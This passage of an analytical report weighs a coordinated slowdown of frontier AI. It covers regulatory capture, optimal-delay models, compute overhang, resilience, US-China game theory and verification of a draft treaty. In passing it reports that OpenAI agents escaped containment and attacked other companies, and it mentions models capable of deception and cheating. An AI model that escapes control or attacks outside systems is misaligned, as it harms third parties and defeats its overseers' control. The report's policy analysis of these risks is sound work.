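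Open records would let outsiders see which companies asked for a rule and what evidence they supplied. Moss and Carpenter also recommend independent experts, consumer advocates attached to the regulator, and staff whose job is to argue against its plans. They think defences like these already keep the worst regulatory capture rare in the United States, though much of their evidence comes from case studies.

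Moss and Carpenter also explain when capture is bad enough to justify abolishing a rule. Suppose a rule prevents $10 billion of harm a year and costs $4 billion. If company influence wastes another $3 billion, the public still gains $3 billion. Moss and Carpenter call this weak capture and would repair the rule. If the influence wastes $7 billion, the public loses $1 billion, and repeal is reasonable. Nobody can fill in these numbers for frontier AI. People who expect a catastrophe will tolerate a good deal of favouritism in a rule that might prevent one, while people who doubt the danger will see no benefit that justifies it.

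### Which forms are most exposed

| Form of coordination | How it could protect incumbents | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Members could keep useful warnings from outsiders | Low if every developer receives them |
| Legally required audits above a high threshold | Fixed costs could burden growing companies | Low at first, higher if the threshold becomes outdated |
| A speed limit set by law and run by a public agency | It could preserve the leaders' order | Moderate |
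| Standards and certificates controlled by leading developers | They could favour their own methods, and customers could avoid everyone else | High |
| A general ban on open-weight models | It would remove the cheapest competitors | High |
| A private pact to slow down, with an antitrust exemption | Companies could agree to compete less without public control | Highest |

The ranking depends mainly on who writes the terms and whether newcomers can meet them. A private pact scores badly on the first point because the companies that gain from slower competition would set the pace, and an antitrust exemption would remove their customers' main way to challenge them. A speed limit set by law could have the same effect on prices, but legislators could change it and courts could review how the agency applied it.

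The Standards Authority is the most immediate concern because its founders plan to launch it soon. It would be less likely to protect them from competition if smaller developers and independent experts could outvote them, and if it judged models by their test results instead of requiring developers to build them in a particular way.

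## Could slowing down together do more harm than good?

A joint slowdown that gave no company an advantage could still be a mistake. It would delay any benefits the next models might bring, and the delay could make a disaster more likely.

### The price of waiting

Amodei wants to slow AI down, but he also thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, some people would die because a slowdown delayed their cures.

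Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs those deaths against the danger of AI itself. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, counts only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives safely, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

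(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Those limits compare launching immediately with never launching, but a slowdown is a choice about how long to wait. While people wait, research makes the launch safer, but in Bostrom's basic model 2.5% of them die each year. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting the first year lowers the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people die who would have survived the launch. These effects nearly balance, so the best wait is only 8.1 months, when the risk is still almost 19%.

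The best wait changes as Bostrom adds assumptions, each on top of the last.

| Assumption added | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years of life count for less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a safe launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| An extra year is worth less to someone who already has many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

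In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent. The label fits the first column better than the second, where the best delay is often close to a decade.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, answered Bostrom in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint", his term for deliberately holding back what AI can do. He points out that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, which is less than a third of Bostrom's rate. In Bostrom's basic model, the lower rate lengthens the best wait at a 20% risk from 8 months to about 11 years. The best wait is probably somewhat shorter than that, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

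Carlsmith also objects to leaving out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only living people is the correct stance. Carlsmith guesses that the risk from other threats to humanity, such as engineered pandemics, is 0.1% a year. He concludes that a delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, which he expects to be easy for the first few years.

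The harm from waiting is therefore a good objection to a slowdown that continues after the danger has become small or safety research has stalled. It is a much weaker objection to a delay of a year or two when the risk is around 20% and falling, especially since medical researchers would still benefit from existing models in the meantime.

### Two kinds of danger

Delay can also change the danger. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk is the danger of living with technology that already exists, such as models that criminals can use today, and it grows with time. Step risk is the danger of building something new whose behaviour nobody yet knows, and people face it whenever they take that step, however long they wait first.

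Suppose existing models carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month, and the next generation carries a one-off chance of 4%. If developers build it after a year, the total risk is about 5%. If they wait two years and learn nothing, it is about 6%. But if researchers use the second year to halve the next generation's risk to 2%, the total falls to about 4%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk "may easily be high". In their simplest case, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. If v is the speed of progress at each level, the total hazard is

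X = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA,

and the chance of surviving is e^(−X). Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level, so X falls, provided it was finite to begin with. A society that crosses a range with a hazard of 0.5% a year in 10 years instead of 20 halves the danger from that range. Growth also makes people richer and so more willing to give up consumption for safety.

Slowing down can make survival more likely if safety improves with time rather than with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold also rises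 at a fixed rate whatever developers do, which is one reason slowing down helps in their model.

Slowing down reduces step risk only if taking a step faster makes it more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the hazard, or risk per unit of time, as rising with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard but halves the time, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard, so the total risk doubles. A developer that trains three new models at once may miss a warning that it would have noticed by training them one after another. This suggests that ζ is above 1, but nobody has measured it.

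Two features of the theory limit what it implies for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly consider speeding up all technology, including vaccines and other protection, whereas pacing would slow AI capabilities and let safety research continue. They also assume that a single planner chooses safety policy for everyone. In a 2019 discussion of the paper's first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of losing to a rival can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people become, which describes an AI race better than the single-planner assumption does.

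The argument for speed is strongest when most of the danger comes from existing technology and faster progress would bring protection sooner. A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* describes the opposite case, where risk is low now but would rise to a high peak with further progress. Standing still might then be better, at least for a while. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement to be the most dangerous step will think this is AI's current situation.

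### Computing power that piles up

Developers would probably keep adding chips during a pause in capability research. When the pause ended, they could use all those chips at once and advance faster than before. Bostrom lists this "overhang" among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that people would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate models.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates the effect using the same takeoff scenario as the race model. Compute quadruples during a one-year pause, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research restarts at twice its original speed.

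In this model, the jump after a pause makes people slightly safer, even if nobody learns anything during the pause. A one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, because the early models are not very dangerous and developers spend less time with the dangerous later ones. If the pause starts after about month 13, waiting with a dangerous model does more harm than catching up prevents. A steady slowdown without learning is worse, and in one of Gan's examples it raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points. These results assume that ζ is 1. If haste makes each step more dangerous, the jump could easily raise the risk.

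A rule can prevent the jump by limiting capability research after the pause as well as during it. With four times the compute, a developer needs only an eighth of it for capability research, instead of half, to follow its original path a year late. It can use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. If developers also move their research compute to safety during the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15% in Gan's scenario. That figure, unlike the one-eighth share, depends on a guess about how productive safety research is.

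The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a complete freeze that ends suddenly. It matters less for pacing, where models keep improving and the limit on research compute stays in force. But developers can also accumulate unpublished algorithms, which inspectors cannot count.

### What the extra time would buy

Delay without learning achieves little in these models, so the case for slowing down depends on how developers would use the time. Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 but supports pacing now because AI systems have changed. The 2023 systems could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks, whereas he calls current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

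He probably undervalues work on weak systems. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better. Developers later used the same method to make chatbots follow instructions. Still, researchers can test a fix for deception much better on a model that deceives, so the opportunity for useful research has grown.

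The same reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown again, since researchers will learn even more from next year's models. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once the most powerful system exists and researchers can examine it. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly until then and pause for some months or a few years before release. But that plan requires the developer to keep the system contained while studying it, and OpenAI's much weaker agents escaped in July.

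In Gan's model, pausing early is only slightly worse than pausing at the best time, even when later research is better. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff and half the value of early lessons fades, the best time for a one-year pause is month 9. Pausing at month 9 leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at the start.

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In Gan's model, developers that spend a pause only serving customers learn at half the usual rate, so a rule that stops capability research should probably also require safety work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would instead use the time to make humans intelligent enough to solve the safety problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade. He would rather use AI systems to speed up safety research, and he thinks the first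 few years of a delay would be the most valuable.

### Rivalry as protection

Slowing down together could also make developers more alike. In September 2026, Law360 reported that the EU's top antitrust enforcer considers competition a way to reduce the risks of AI. Rivals can try different approaches to safety, look for faults in one another's models and give customers an alternative when one of them fails.

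Suppose three developers each use a different method of keeping models under control, and each method has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three methods are flawed is 0.1%, compared with 10% if everyone uses the same method. But using different methods also raises the chance that at least one is flawed from 10% to 27%.

Rivalry protects people when they can recover from one developer's failure by turning to another. For example, a hospital whose AI model stops working can switch to a competitor's. But if a single escaped model could do irreversible harm, three developers are more dangerous than one, unless the other two have models that can stop it. Different developers' models also often have the same flaws, because developers train on much of the same text and copy one another's methods.

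This objection applies mainly to a standard that prescribes one method, or to a plan to merge the developers into one project. A speed limit lets developers keep trying different methods, and may give them more time to compare the results.

### Resilience before restraint

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. They would put effort into reforming institutions rather than slowing down together, and they consider resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

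Resilience has an advantage over any rule on frontier training because it works regardless of who built the model. A hospital with secure software and offline backups is safer from an attack involving either an open-weight model or a leading one. Resilience is also useful if the fears about superintelligence turn out to be wrong.

Putting resilience first makes sense if AI's dangers spread through society gradually and people can repair the damage. Slow adoption offers less protection when the danger begins inside a developer. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies before any customer had adopted them. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. If it did, society might have no chance to recover. Resilience also takes time to build, and a slowdown could provide some of that time.

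### When restraint becomes the danger

Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve or refuse new models without owning any, much as the FAA approves aircraft without building them. But a single merged project would control the technology itself, and so might a country strong enough to stop everyone else. Slowing down could also let authoritarian states gain ground.

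Enforcement becomes more intrusive the longer a slowdown lasts. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, or in three to four years at the slower rate Patel and Han estimate. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor research as well as chips, and Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to be sure that nobody was cheating "extremely scary". He thinks counting chips might be enough for a few years but is doubtful about a pause lasting decades.

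Bostrom warns that if developers pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, the public will be less willing to support another one when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects with less outside scrutiny. A pause that politicians promised would be brief could also become permanent.

Carlsmith still wants governments and companies to build the ability to slow down, and to use it when the evidence calls for it. He wants them to decide at each new level of capability whether it is safe enough to continue, instead of relying on one long pause. He would not demand formal proof of safety, because other dangers continue while people wait for it. He also accepts that restraint could at some point become the worse choice, even if AI still posed a significant risk.

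## Can coordination work between rival states?

A US law slowing AI development would not bind developers in China. Critics object that if only American companies slowed down, the same dangerous models would arrive a few months later and China would have them first. President Trump gave this reason for rejecting Amodei's proposal in September 2026. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had argued in 2025 that a halt by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the institute's warning as the prevailing view and uses game theory to argue that it can be wrong.

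### How long the American lead is

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the Chinese lag at 3 to 12 months in a report translated in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026).

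Amodei warned in September that agents able to take over the internet could be 6 to 12 months away. If an American company built them, a Chinese company trailing by the average lag would have them about seven months later.

The United States' lead over China limits how much time it can gain by slowing down alone. Suppose the lead is seven months and Chinese developers keep their present speed. If American developers halve their speed, the Chinese catch up after 14 months, when American models are seven months behind where they would have been. If the Americans stop completely, the Chinese catch up after seven months, and the delay is again seven months. However the Americans spread the slowdown, they cannot delay the first dangerous model by more than their lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than a seven-month lead would allow.

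An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers if they derive much of their capability from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China produces with its own chips, staff and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, distillation and the use of American models. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may matter a great deal and looks relatively easy to fix.

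In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's roughly nine-to-one lead in compute matters more than a lead of a few months. One leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. American companies could therefore give up some of their lead to work on safety and still keep pace with China afterwards. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI models.

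Parrack acknowledges that this argument is weaker if China pools its chips or evades export controls. If China combined all its compute in one project, and three American companies shared all of theirs equally, each company would have only three times as much as the Chinese project. A lead in compute also does not prevent theft. Parrack counts time to secure American companies against spies as a benefit of pacing, since a thief who copied a model's weights could erase the lead overnight.

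### Slowing down within the lead, or by agreement

Amodei wants democracies to slow down first and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Meanwhile, he would keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. Mowshowitz summarises the argument as saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills for this purpose. One of them, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required exported chips to include location verification.

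Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replies that this would take many years, because even with AI's help, researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. No estimate of the American lead is close to that long, so the group thinks a slowdown within that lead would be far too short, and that very low risk probably requires a deal with China.

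The group favours an immediate pause partly because it would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government tried to slow China down.

The disagreement is mostly about how long safety research needs. If it needs one year, tighter export controls might extend the lead over China enough to provide that time. If it needs ten, no export control will be enough, and the choice is between an agreement and a large risk. Export controls may also make an agreement harder to reach, because they give China a reason to see the whole proposal as an attempt to hold it back.

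### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose once, either to race towards superintelligence or to pause for safety. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets a payoff of 1 and the other country gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything, and if W is 0, it makes no difference who wins. If the winner loses control, both countries lose C, which can be much larger than 1. A winner that paused never loses control, but one that raced has a safety level s of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of losing control.

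A contest function turns a country's lead into its chance of winning. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes. With no lead, P is 50%. A country that races against a pausing rival gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ, and its chance of winning becomes

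P/(P + (1 − P)e^(−B)).

If σ is 0.15, then B is 1, and two evenly matched countries go from 50% each to 73% for the one that races and 27% for the one that pauses.

Against a pausing rival, a country does at least as well by pausing too when

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1,

where P is now that country's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. Against a racing rival, it does at least as well by pausing when

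C ≥ sW(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

The table gives the results when the winner takes everything. In the lower two rows, the leader is far enough ahead to win 73% of the time if both countries make the same choice.

| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses when C is at least | Pauses even if its rival races when C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two level countries | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Leader | 0.1 | 1.6 |
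| Follower | 2.1 | 6.1 |

For two evenly matched countries, a C below 1.1 produces a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. Above 3.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, they are in a stag hunt. At a C of 2, for example, a country gets a payoff of 0.50 by pausing and 0.40 by racing if its rival pauses. If its rival races, it gets 0.05 by pausing and 0.13 by racing. It should therefore pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 44% likely to pause.

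When one country is ahead, the follower is harder to persuade to pause. At a C between 1.6 and 2.1, the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 2.1, both pause. A wider lead raises the follower's threshold further, up to a limit of 3.2, although a follower that far behind is also unlikely to win. In this model, export controls that widened the American lead would make China less willing to join a moratorium.

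A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for level countries fall from 1.1 and 3.9 to 0.5 and 2.4. Greater certainty about how to build superintelligence makes a pause harder, because taking a risk then gives a more reliable advantage. If the uncertainty, σ, falls from 0.15 to 0.1, the thresholds rise from 1.1 and 3.9 to 1.6 and 8.9.

### How much depends on the assumptions

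The model assumes that a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe. If a winner that had paused still faced a 5% chance of catastrophe, and racing gave the same boost as before, two evenly matched countries would need a C of 2.0 instead of 1.1 to sustain a joint pause. This would weaken the case for a moratorium but not eliminate it.

A more important assumption is that a country that pauses while its rival races still has a 27% chance of winning. That is plausible for a short pause but not for one of several years. If a racing country always beat a paused one, two evenly matched countries would still keep to a joint moratorium if C was at least 2.3. But neither would ever gain by pausing alone, however bad the catastrophe, because its rival would win and create the same 15% risk of catastrophe. The model therefore supports a mutual moratorium much more strongly than a unilateral one.

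The size of W is also open to dispute. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which amounts to setting W at 1. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slight advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, there would be less reason to assume that the United States could still control it. A higher W may therefore come with a higher C.

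Governments act on what they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards as evidence that concern is rising. Two of the paper's seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the open letters. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Europe, and none of it shows what China's leaders think. The American government has since become more hostile to slowing down.

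Because each country in the model chooses only once, neither can respond if the other breaks a moratorium. Real governments could respond by resuming training, but only if they discovered the cheating in time. This threat might sustain an agreement, as it does between developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Three treaties between rivals

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in fridges and spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, had backed international limits the year before and was working on substitutes. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and rich members later paid poorer ones to switch. Every country eventually joined. Cheating could also be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and a year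 later they traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly.

No substitute offers the benefits of more capable AI without its dangers, and training runs leave no detectable trace in the atmosphere. Trade penalties would be easier to copy, since a country that could not buy advanced chips would have trouble training frontier models. But the threat would work less well on countries that can make their own chips, which China is learning to do.

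The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss violations and expose companies' secrets. Inspecting AI development presents the same two problems, because dangerous and ordinary research look alike and inspectors would see valuable commercial information.

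The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles, although they trusted each other no more than the United States and China do now. The first agreements, in 1972, limited things that satellites could see, such as missile silos and submarines. In 1983 an American satellite found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke one of these agreements, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 added inspections on the ground. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

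The 1972 limits covered missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. A treaty that capped AI chips could similarly lead each country to work harder on algorithms that get more from the chips it was allowed.

### What a rival could count

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They fear that two countries could each overestimate their own strength and go to war. Their warning applies fully to what a model can do, but less to the equipment that trains it.

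| | What a rival state could check | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Output of the few factories that make them, and sales records | Smuggled chips, and older ones in scattered places |
| Large data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, by satellite | A training run spread over many smaller sites |
| What the chips are doing | Training or serving customers, if inspectors have access | Research that looks like ordinary use |
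| Released models | Abilities, by testing them | Stronger models that remain unreleased |
| Algorithms and model weights | Very little | Almost everything, since both fit on a small drive |

Governments already test some models from rival states without a treaty. In July 2026, British and American government institutes published the results of a joint test of how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could attack computer systems (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). But a country that wanted to break an agreement would keep its best model secret, so outsiders couldn't test it.

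Chips are the best thing to count because frontier training needs thousands of them and they are expensive and specialised. If China makes more of its own chips, however, foreign governments will have fewer sales records to follow. If better algorithms let a country train a dangerous model on a few hundred chips, inspectors would have to find much smaller sites. An agreement is therefore easier to check if countries start counting chips early, even before they agree on any limit.

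### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

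The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek-R1, which its Chinese developer released in January 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit, so companies could not train another model on that scale. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

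Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each completed 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would take about 18 days to reach the amount of computation that requires approval and nearly five years to reach the amount that is banned. Anyone trying to cheat would therefore need many more chips, which would be harder to hide.

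Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, power use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what a chip was doing. The United States and China could each verify compliance independently, so neither would have to trust the other's inspectors or an international agency.

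Because better algorithms would make permitted training runs more powerful, the draft also restricts some AI research. This is the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and legal bans, but the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a determined state can conceal research. Countries that refused to join would face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects. Taking such action against a nuclear power could start a conflict.

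Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, but warn that further advances could weaken it. They write that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and propose introducing the treaty in stages. Lifland's group cites their plan as one possible model for a deal with China.

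### Diplomacy in 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up an incident hotline. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not reveal a secret training run, because each side decides what to report.

The countries also have an official dialogue on AI. IFP, an American policy research group, recommends using it to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This would suit both Amodei and Lifland's group, since the preparations would be useful whether the countries later agreed on a short or long slowdown.

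In official statements, China supports international rules on AI but objects to American control of the technology. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for AI to remain under human control and opposes exclusive groups and barriers to other countries' AI development. China also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. None of these statements commits China to limiting its training runs.

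The Chinese commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as if it were American policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. These objections concern the terms Amodei offered, so they don't show how China would respond to equal limits on both countries. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

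On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could give them a common standard for reporting incidents through their hotline. The plan, as Britain has described it, does not include inspections of one country by another or a limit on training.
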